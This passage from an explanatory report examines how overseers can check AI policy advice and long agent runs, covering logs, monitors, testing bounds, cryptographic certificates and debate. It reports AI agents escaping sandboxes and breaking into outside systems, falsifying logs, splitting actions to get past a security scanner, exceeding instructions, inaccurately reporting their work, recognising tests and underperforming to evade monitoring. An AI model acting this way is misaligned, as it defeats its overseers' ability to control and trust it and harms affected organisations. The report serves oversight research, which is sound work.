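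Agents with opposite beliefs reported different and often opposite results. On immigration, the average gap between the two sides was 0.020, or 72% of the gap that Miao and colleagues measured between human teams with opposing views. After shuffling the data removed any real connection between immigration and people's attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained, which can only have come from the agents' choices.

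Most of the analyses passed review. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160. Miao and colleagues also had people with doctoral-level training in statistics review summaries of 40 analyses, with three reviewers for each, and a majority passed 31 of them. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so an adviser with a preferred conclusion could commission 100 of them for about $168 and submit the one that best supported it.

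Stating the question more precisely is not enough to prevent this. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps even when they fixed in advance the quantity every agent had to estimate. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also fixed the quantity, and independent runs still often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis.

A log of the whole search is more useful, because it shows how the bias develops. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results, and the gap grew as they decided what to try next. Miao and colleagues also propose an "m-value", the probability that another reasonable analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having AI agents run many plausible analyses and record every one. By this measure, 13.5% of the human analyses in the immigration study were among the most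 extreme 5%.

An extreme result may still be right, since the best method may be one that few analysts would choose. The agents may also overlook good methods. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents studied the same stock-market data and never proposed some of the choices that human researchers had made. A single choice explained up to 95% of the differences between agents on one hypothesis, but on another the most important choice explained only 14%. When one choice explains most of the differences, an overseer can ask an expert about it instead of reviewing the whole analysis.

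### How well do experts predict policy trials?

If no trial exists, a government may ask experts what one would find. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The forecasters overestimated the effects, but their average forecast was a fairly good guide to the actual effect. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

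Averaging experts' forecasts makes them much more accurate. Otis, in *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, collected forecasts from 863 academic experts for seven large trials. Individual experts identified the better of two policies 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The average forecast of 30 experts identified it 86% of the time. Practical experience may help too. Most forecasters overestimated the effects of the government nudges, but DellaVigna and Linos found that people who worked on nudges were almost perfectly calibrated.

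AI systems can now make useful forecasts of this kind. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of studies, mostly randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a common scale for comparing effects on different outcomes), compared with 0.082 for a method that predicted the average effect in the other papers.

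That error looks tiny partly because most of the effects were small. Predicting no effect every time would have given a mean squared error of 0.040, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 0.021. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of 0.20 and about 0.15 standard deviations. Some of the model's error came from chance variation in the studies. Its forecasts were a real improvement on assuming no effect, but Vivalt didn't compare the models with human experts on the same questions. A good record on trials also gives less support to a prediction about a national tax, which nobody can test in the same way.

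### Wicked problems

The design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber doubted that policy problems have correct answers at all. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, distinguished "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, from "wicked" ones. They counted nearly all public policy as wicked, including decisions about tax rates. Four of the ten features they listed bear directly on checking:

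- A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Smoking might be a problem of low prices, addiction, advertising or stress, and each description suggests a different remedy.
- There is no stopping rule. A mathematician can tell when an equation is solved, but a planner stops when time, money or patience runs out.
- There is no ultimate test of a solution. Its consequences continue for years, and later harm may outweigh the early benefits.
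- People can't undo an attempt. A city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then put everything back as it was.

If Rittel and Webber are right, policy advice fails the first two of the five conditions. They thought a society with many competing values has no undisputed definition of the public good.

The main criticism is that the label is an exaggeration. The public-policy scholars John Alford and Brian Head argued in 2017 that people use it too freely, and that problems differ by degree in complexity and in how much the people involved disagree. The nudge trials also contradict the idea that governments can't learn by trial and error. An agency can send two versions of a letter, count the replies and use whichever got more the next month.

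One objection is that the agency had already decided what counted as success. A trial can show which letter gets more people to pay a fine, but not whether the fine is fair. A later government can cut the tobacco tax again, but any smuggling networks that grew up in the meantime may survive. Both sides have a point, because one policy can contain tame and wicked parts. Measuring how the tax affects sales is difficult but fairly tame, while deciding whether the benefits outweigh the harms is less tame.

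Suppose the tax prevents 1,000 early deaths a year and costs two million continuing smokers €200 each. That is €400 million a year, or €400,000 for each death prevented, leaving aside what the government does with the money. An AI system can then advise the government to "raise the tax if preventing an early death is worth more than €400,000 to you." Anyone can check the division, but no source or calculation can certify the government's answer, which also depends on whether it thinks the state should discourage adults from smoking.

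### Who has judged AI-written advice?

Evaluations of AI policy work have mostly relied on readers' opinions. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), three experts compared human and AI recommendations on Chinese social security without knowing who had written them. The researchers set no criteria, to avoid steering the experts, and derived categories from their comments afterwards. For *PolicyPulse* (2025), 11 policy experts compared an AI tool for summarising evidence with their own methods.

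In the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich, AI agents write economic policy papers, which compete in a tournament with papers by people (Zampa, 2026, *Following the Crowd*). The judge is also an AI, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which reads two complete papers and picks the better one (*The Ideation Bottleneck*, 2026). It judges each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, in case it favours whichever paper comes first. Its criteria include rigorous methods and honesty about limitations. But it sees only the finished paper, so it could miss the kind of selective reporting that got past the reviewers in Miao and colleagues' experiment.

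*Sci2Pol* (2025) uses a grader that compares an AI-written policy brief with the scientific paper it summarises and gives separate marks for depth, unsupported claims, readability and practical usefulness. A fluent brief with an invented number should therefore score well for readability and badly for unsupported claims. A claim counts as supported if the grader can trace it to the scientific paper, so a brief that repeats the paper's mistakes can still get full marks.

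Separate marks matter because advice can become more persuasive and less accurate at the same time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with about 77,000 people in Britain and checked the models' factual claims. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. An overseer who rewards an AI adviser for convincing ministers could produce the same effect.

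### Why correct parts don't certify the recommendation

| Part of the advice | Stated criterion | Short evidence in time | Cheap check | Sound against selected answers | Covers what matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual premises | Yes | Yes, the source | Yes | Yes for each fact, no for the choice of facts | No |
| Arithmetic | Yes | Yes, the calculation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal compatibility | Partly | Yes if a statute clearly settles it, otherwise perhaps not until a court rules | Usually, for a lawyer | Only in part | No |
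| Causal prediction | Yes, once someone defines the outcome | Partly, from earlier studies | Rerunning an analysis is cheap, but a new trial isn't | No | Only the outcomes it includes |
| Ranking by value | Only if someone states the weights | None for the weights themselves | Yes, once the weights are fixed | Only for the calculation | Closest to yes |

All five parts of the tobacco advice could be correct and the tax could still achieve only a quarter of what the government expected. Sales might fall by exactly 4%, as the system predicted, but if smokers replace three-quarters of the missing cigarettes with smuggled ones, smoking falls by only 1%.

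The overseer could ask for a sixth part about smuggling, but the advice might also have left out a cheaper policy, such as a stop-smoking service that might have cut smoking by 3%. A list of correct statements doesn't prove the universal claim that the advice omits nothing important. An AI system whose own goals favor the tax can mislead the government using only true statements, by leaving out the smuggling and the service.

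A second AI system can search for omissions, and each one it finds gives the overseer something specific to check. The evidence is usually weaker than an input that makes a program fail, because the overseer can't quickly test whether the tax increases smuggling. The government could raise the tax in one region first and survey smokers there about all the cigarettes they smoke, including smuggled ones. That would delay the national decision by a year or more, and the region's smokers would pay the higher price in the meantime.

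## Can an agent's long run of actions be checked before its consequences appear?

An AI agent acts through tools such as a web browser, a file system or a company's payment software, whereas an AI adviser leaves the final step to somebody else. Suppose an agent must pay every supplier invoice due in March. It reads emails, matches invoices to orders, corrects records and sends payments, taking 2,000 steps in all. The overseer has the goal, a log of the steps, and the end state, which here means the accounts and bank balances as the agent left them.

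From these, the overseer has to judge three claims:

- The agent reached the goal, so the suppliers have their money.
- It did nothing forbidden, such as sending more than €10,000 without a manager's approval.
- Nothing harmful will follow from what it did.

A checker can often tell from the end state whether an agent reached its goal. If the task was to pay invoices, the checker can compare them with the bank's record of payments. The end state shows much less about whether the agent broke a rule, because an agent that paid from the wrong account might leave the same list of settled invoices. Whether harm will follow depends on events that haven't happened yet, such as a supplier complaining that its money went to someone else.

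### Safety and liveness properties

Researchers who prove programs correct distinguish safety properties from liveness properties, terms that Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. A safety property has the form "X never happens". "Safety" is a technical term here, so even "the agent never opens a file on a Tuesday" is a safety property. An agent violates such a property at a particular step and cannot undo the violation later, so the log up to that step is a certificate that the agent broke the rule.

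A liveness property has the form "X eventually happens". No finite log can refute it, because X could still happen at the next step. If the agent is only required to pay an invoice eventually, an overseer who finds it unpaid after 2,000 steps can't prove that the agent has failed.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the standard definitions in 1985. They treated a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of runs:

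- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that lies in P.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent pays each invoice exactly once" combines the safety property "it never pays an invoice twice" with the liveness property "it eventually pays each invoice".

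An overseer can make a goal much easier to check by adding a deadline, which turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, if the goal is "The agent pays every invoice by March 31", the log shows that the agent failed if it reaches the end of March with an invoice unpaid.

The requirement that nothing harmful will ever follow from the agent's actions has the form of a safety property, so any violation will appear at some definite time. But it also covers everything that happens in the world after the agent stops. The log doesn't record those events, and the overseer may have to decide before the log ends.

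### What a log can certify

The claim that no step in this log broke the €10,000 rule is universal, but it covers only 2,000 steps, and a program can quickly test them all. A complete and accurate log is therefore an efficient certificate of compliance with any rule that a program can test.

To keep the log accurate, the overseer needs a separate system to write it. That system can include in each entry a hash of the previous one and store the latest hash elsewhere, so that anyone can detect later changes. This protects entries only once they are in the log. If the agent controls the computer that reports the results of its commands, the log may still contain a false result.

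Investigators faced this problem after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified some of the recorded activity. The changes METR found were small tests, but it might have missed more skilful ones.

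According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both findings can be right if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received. An overseer needs to know which records an agent can access.

The transcripts were also so long that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. In six days, it used about $400,000 worth of credits for OpenAI's models. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for experiments and for analysing the agents' messages to one another. Testing a log against a fixed rule costs almost nothing by comparison, because it doesn't require working out what an agent was trying to do.

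### When each step looks acceptable

A rule about single actions can miss what a series of actions achieves. The office agent could send €18,000 to one supplier in twenty payments of €900, none of which needs approval. A rule that limits the running total would catch this, and a program could still check it in one pass through the log. But somebody has to think of that rule, and an overseer who doesn't know which combinations are dangerous has about 2 million pairs of steps to check in a 2,000-step log, and about 1.3 billion groups of three.

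OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. After a security scanner blocked one of its actions, the model took a series of steps that could each look acceptable but together achieved what the scanner was meant to prevent. OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour.

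OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can stop the agent and alert its user. To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process that the agent had permission to stop on its machine. The outcome was partly luck, because the command timed out before it took effect.

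Unlike a fixed rule, such a monitor can take intentions and context into account. But it is not a sound verifier, and good results on known failures are limited evidence that it will catch new ones.

### Attaching a proof to an action

Checking a log after the run is too late for a payment that nobody can recall. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that agents attach a proof to an important action before it takes effect:

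1. The operator writes the policy as a logical formula.
2. A compiler turns the formula, together with the details of the proposed action, into polynomial equations.
3. The agent, or a program working for it, produces a short cryptographic proof that the equations have a solution.
4. The receiving system, such as the bank's software, checks the proof and refuses the action if the check fails.

In the translation, zero stands for true and any positive number stands for false. The statement "a equals r" becomes (a − r)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a payment must go to the supplier's registered account, r, and must have the approval of manager 7 or manager 9. If a is the account in the proposed payment and c is the approver's number, the policy becomes:

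*(a − r)² + (c − 7)²(c − 9)² = 0.*

Neither part can be negative, so the sum is zero only if the payment meets both requirements. If the approver is manager 8, the second part equals 1 and the bank refuses the payment.

The proof shows that some evidence w satisfies the equations, which is the kind of claim found in NP. Here w might include the manager's signed approval. With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank can confirm that such evidence exists without seeing it. Unlike an ordinary NP certificate, this kind of proof is sound only under cryptographic assumptions, and even then a false claim has a tiny chance of passing.

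The agent must supply evidence even when its claim is true. In Gabbay's example, a table of powers that correctly lists 2² = 4 still fails the check if it leaves out 2¹ = 2, because the entry for 2² has to point to the step before it. Similarly, a bank would refuse a payment that complies with the policy but arrives without proof that it does.

The idea resembles Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code, but the proof covers one action rather than a whole program. The operator can therefore use this approach with an agent whose inner workings nobody understands.

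As with proofs about programs, the specification is the main weakness. Gabbay acknowledges that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is wise or that the compiler translated it correctly. The data can also be wrong. If a fraudster has tricked the company into registering a false account number, the proof will confirm that the money is going to the registered account, even though it belongs to the fraudster. Some policies are also hard to write. "Don't send confidential files to outsiders" requires a definition of "confidential" that covers every file the agent might open.

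Gabbay's paper is a proposal with small worked examples. An efficient cryptographic version was still being developed, and measuring the computing resources needed to produce the proofs was left for later work.

### Small error rates over long runs

If an agent has an independent probability e of making an error at each step, a run of n steps has no errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an average of one error per 1,000 steps, a 2,000-step run has about a 13.5% chance of having no errors.

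| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 13.5% | Below 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 81.9% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 99.95% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

To complete 99% of 2,000-step runs without a mistake, an agent needs an error rate of about 1 in 200,000.

Real runs don't fit the formula exactly. Many mistakes do no harm, as when an agent mistypes a file name, sees the error message and tries again. Mistakes also tend to cluster. If the same average number of errors came in bursts of ten, about 82% of 2,000-step runs would have no errors, and the rest would have at least ten each.

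The risk can also grow as a run goes on. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to explore beyond their permitted environment and join other agents' unauthorised activity. OpenAI set those budgets itself, so the pattern probably isn't only due to hard tasks taking longer. In its work on long-running models, the company also found that they became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped.

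The same arithmetic applies to monitors. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless steps, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 86.5% of harmless 2,000-step runs. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its new safeguards cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt less often. Fewer interruptions make an agent more useful, but the tuning must not let more bad actions through.

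### How many clean runs are enough?

An overseer who can't certify a single run may still be able to estimate how often runs go wrong. Suppose n independent trials produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives

*p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of test series of this length would have no failures. That is why the 3,000 clean software tests in an earlier section gave a bound of 1 in 1,000. A bound of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 clean trials under the conditions the agent will meet in deployment. One failure in 300,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 63,000.

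Developers can run many copies of an agent at once. If each trial takes two hours, 300,000 trials would take one copy 68 years but 1,000 copies only 25 days. But if a mistake takes six months to cause harm, developers have to wait six months to see that harm, however many copies they run.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high. At that rate, a company that runs an agent a million times a month could have ten failures. That might be acceptable if each failure means a late payment, but not if it means a leaked medical database.

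Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined this problem in 1993 for life-critical software, such as flight controls. Designers of such systems may aim for fewer than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to support that claim, which is about 342,000 years for one computer or 34 years for 10,000 computers. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing can't establish such low rates. They also concluded that having several separately written programs check one another wouldn't solve the problem. Calculating the programs' combined failure rate would require assuming that they fail independently, and confirming this at such low rates would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

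### Why clean trials may not carry over

The 3/n bound applies only if deployment resembles the trials. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise computer systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ChatGPT product. Results from one setup may therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 in another. A bound of 1 in 100,000 from the safer setup would be compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000 in the riskier one.

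Delayed triggers also weaken the bound, because trials can end before the failure occurs. Suppose an agent writes a program that deletes old records at the end of each financial year, but a mistake makes it delete the wrong ones. If the company runs 300,000 trials in June, none reaches the end of the year, so they provide no evidence about this failure. A malicious agent could choose a delayed trigger for this reason.

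If a model can recognise tests, the trials may be unrepresentative without anyone noticing. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 30,000 of the 300,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real, and the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the trials give no bound. The overseer usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises.

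In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Given one transcript of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Developers have since released much stronger models. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its reasoning is substantially harder to monitor. In tests of whether it could evade monitoring, it sometimes avoided detection by deliberately underperforming.

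Models can also mistake reality for a test. In one of the incidents described below, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that its actions would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the computer's 2026 date as a sign that somebody had staged the environment. More realistic tests could therefore make this mistake more likely, if models learn from them that a realistic setting may still be a test.

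Results for one version of a model may also not apply to the next. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves, showing that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a safe version will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. That is too strong as a guide to practice. A fixed filter that updates can't alter keeps its guarantee however much the agent behind it changes, just as a program without permission to delete files can't delete them however its code is rewritten.

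### Agents that left their test environments

In the Hugging Face incident, the records contained warnings well before the damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that should have been isolated first exchanged messages on May 12. Later that month, an internal team observed such messages and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Agents overloaded an internal service on July 4, and OpenAI resumed testing on July 7 after making repairs. The agents reached the internet again on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19.

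Better logs alone would not have prevented this, because people had seen some of the evidence without understanding it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is made with hindsight, because the company improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour during the investigation.

The incident also shows that an end state may not reveal how an agent reached it. To pass the test, an agent had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by breaking into a program in a specified way. Most of the agents on the message board had already worked out the flag by cheating. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so it would have accepted their answers. The agents wrongly believed that it also checked their method, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that check. Many had tasks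 that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed.

The news led Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Across six of these runs, models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic did not find any of the three until late July. The two organisations that it could reach by then had noticed nothing. A review of 10,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 64% chance of missing all six.

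OpenAI's agents had to break out, but the Claude models already had internet access because of a misconfiguration. Their instructions had described a simulation without it. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, Mythos 5 concluded that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

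Unclear limits also contributed to an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions there during a cybersecurity test that allowed internet access. Nobody had told the agents explicitly what they could use the internet for, so an overseer would have had no explicit rule on its use to check their logs against.

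Ordinary office work has produced failures too. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI asked agents in April to complete a workbook using only local files. When they had trouble sharing files, one of them uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others a link. The finished workbook might still have looked perfect, but a program could have caught the upload by comparing the log with the instruction, or a network restriction could have prevented it.

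These cases don't show how common such failures are. By August, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of runs and an estimate of how many incidents went unnoticed. OpenAI has similarly warned that its published reports describe individual cases rather than how often models misbehave, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

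### The model that OpenAI held back

Tests before release can still give a developer good reason not to release a model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

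A log that shows the model exceeding its instructions proves that it did so, much as an input that crashes a program proves that the program has a bug. OpenAI therefore did not need to prove that the model would cause harm.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less likely than before to give up when a task became difficult. This made OpenAI's decision harder, because users want persistence but a persistent agent might also keep going without permission.

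The inaccurate accounts matter for everyday oversight because a manager who receives a 2,000-step log will be tempted to read only the agent's summary. The summary can help the manager find the important steps, but it doesn't prove that the agent took them.

### Agent runs and the five conditions

| Claim | Stated criterion | Short evidence in time | Cheap check | Sound against selected answers | Covers what matters |
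|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reached the goal | Yes, if the goal is precise and has a deadline | Yes, the end state | Usually | Only if the agent can't falsify the records | No |
| No action broke a rule that a program can test | Yes | Yes, a complete log or a proof attached to each action | Yes, for a computer | Yes, if the log or proof system is trustworthy | Only what the rules include |
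| The agent kept to the intent of its instructions | Only in part | Partly, the log, which may be very long | No | No | Much of it |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs fail | Yes, once someone defines failure | Only after about 300,000 clean trials | No | No, if the agent recognises tests | Only failures that appear during the trials |
| Nothing harmful will follow | Rarely | No | No | No | Yes |

The claims that a computer can check with little computation leave out most of the later consequences of an agent's actions. An overseer can respond by limiting the possible consequences.

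### Reversible actions, approval points and staged release

A company can have an agent do most of its work in ways that people can undo. The agent can write drafts instead of sending emails, edit copies of files, and place payments in a queue for two days. The overseer then needs to know only that any serious harm will become visible while people can still undo it, rather than that no harm will ever follow. A two-day queue would give the accounts department time to spot a payment of €90,000 that should have been €9,000. It wouldn't help with a fake supplier that auditors discover a year later.

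Information is especially hard to take back. OpenAI's long-running model was instructed to report a result only on Slack, the company's messaging service. It got past its restrictions and also posted the result publicly on GitHub, as the rules of its benchmark required. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. Little harm came of this because the result was a useful training method, but a customer database would have spread just as easily. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a malicious software package ran on 15 real computers in the hour or so before the registry's security system removed it.

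It makes sense to require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo. Reviewing all 2,000 of the office agent's steps for 30 seconds each would take its manager almost 17 hours. If only 20 steps are irreversible, spending five minutes on each would take an hour and 40 minutes. The manager should see the relevant records and running totals as well as the agent's explanation, since the explanation may be wrong and a single payment may be part of a larger pattern. Gabbay's certificates could cover the mechanical checks, such as confirming the account number, leaving the manager to judge whether the payment makes sense.

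Staged release limits how many people a failure can affect while evidence accumulates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by the company's own employees, and release to the public. A model needs to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The company also wants to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as a long-term aim and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

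The 3/n rule shows what staged release can achieve. Suppose the first stage has n runs and no failures, and the next has k times as many. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so the bound on the expected number of failures in the next stage is

*(3/n) × kn = 3k.*

If a company sees no failures in one stage and then does ten times as many runs in the next, it can be 95% confident only that the next stage will average at most 30 failures. If it doubles the number of runs instead, that limit falls to 6. Both limits hold regardless of the first stage's size. Slower expansion therefore helps, provided that conditions stay the same and failures appear before the next expansion.

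Staged release also depends on stopping quickly. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot from an environment that should have been offline. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours more, long enough for an agent that takes a step every five seconds to take 1,800 steps. Under rules that OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the same rate, an agent could take 360 steps in those 30 minutes.

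All three measures work best when people can tolerate and repair a few failures. If a single failure could cause irreparable harm, six expected failures are far too many, and it is safer to withhold the access that would make such a failure possible.

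## Can checking stay cheap when success is a matter of human judgement?

Suppose an AI system drafts a contract with 500 clauses, and the contract is acceptable only if a competent lawyer would accept every clause. Nobody can write a program that applies this criterion, but a lawyer can apply it by reading the whole contract. That is too slow if a company needs thousands of contracts judged, for instance to train the AI system. Theorists have asked whether an overseer can check the claim "a lawyer would accept all 500 clauses" while consulting a lawyer about only a few of them.

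### Human judgement as an oracle

Theorists make the question precise by treating the lawyer as an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can consult without seeing how the answers are produced. The computation sends a question, such as "Is clause 212 acceptable?", and receives a yes or a no. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a long legal contract as an example and notes that an oracle can also represent a database or the web.

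A problem is in NP relative to the oracle if it meets the usual definition of NP, except that the verifier may query the oracle as well as read the certificate.

If we treat the lawyer as an oracle, deciding whether a contract is acceptable is even in P, because a short program can ask the lawyer about its 500 clauses one by one. But the overseer wants to avoid asking those 500 questions, so theorists count questions to the oracle separately from computing time.

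An oracle is an idealised judge. It always gives the same answer to the same question, however persuasive the draft, and in this model its answers are correct by definition. Real lawyers get tired and disagree with one another. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) assumes only that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions people will have to judge.

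### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The verifier can choose questions at random and base each one on the replies so far. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and any prover has at most a small probability of convincing it of a false one. NP is the special case in which the prover sends a single message and the verifier makes no errors.

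Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE by answering its questions. PSPACE includes coNP, so a prover can show that a formula has no solution even if no short certificate exists.

The method turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. Suppose the prover claims that three of the four settings of x and y make "x or y" true. This is the same as claiming that the four values of x + y − xy add up to 3.

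1. The prover adds the expression's values at y = 0 and y = 1, and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier confirms that the values of x + 1 at 0 and 1 add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, which turns x + 1 into 6. The prover sends the original expression with x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. The verifier confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6.
3. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, which turns 5 − 4y into −23. The original expression gives 5 + 7 − 35, which is also −23, so the verifier accepts.

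A prover who claimed that all four settings worked would have to send a wrong line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so the wrong line almost certainly has the wrong value at a random x. The prover then has to send another wrong line in the second step, and the third step almost certainly exposes it. (Real protocols use remainders on division by a large prime.) A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ settings but needs only n rounds.

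The last step fails with a human judge because it needs the value of the expression at x = 5 and y = 7, and a human can judge the expression only when x and y are true or false. A lawyer can judge a clause assuming that a delivery is late or on time, but not assuming that "the delivery is late" has a truth value of 5. A result relativises if it holds for every oracle, and IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Chen, Kalai and Xi report that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute thinks an interactive proof result has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

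### When every judgement matters

No better protocol can work for every oracle. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that for some computations of t steps that consult a random oracle, whose answers have no pattern, the number of questions the verifier asks must grow in proportion to t. This holds even with more rounds of questioning, and even if cheaters are assumed to have limited computing power.

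Suppose clause 212 is the only bad clause in the contract. A dishonest prover can imagine a lawyer who accepts clause 212 but otherwise agrees with the real lawyer, and then behave exactly as an honest prover would if that imaginary lawyer were real. The overseer receives the same messages as for an acceptable contract. The overseer can detect the difference only by asking about clause 212, and asking about 50 random clauses gives a 10% chance of including it.

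Human judgement does have patterns, so the theorem doesn't prove that any particular review must take a lot of work. A lawyer who rejects one clause will probably reject a near copy of it. Chen, Kalai and Xi show that one question to the oracle is enough if its answers come from a low-degree polynomial, which is a very strong pattern. But nobody has found such a pattern in legal judgement, and most proposals rely on other assumptions.

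### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Suppose one system tells a lawyer that all 500 clauses of a contract are acceptable. If clause 212 is bad, the opposing system can point to it, and the lawyer only has to read that clause. The claim that every clause is acceptable has no short certificate, but a bad clause is a short certificate that the claim is false, and debate gives the opposing system a reason to supply it.

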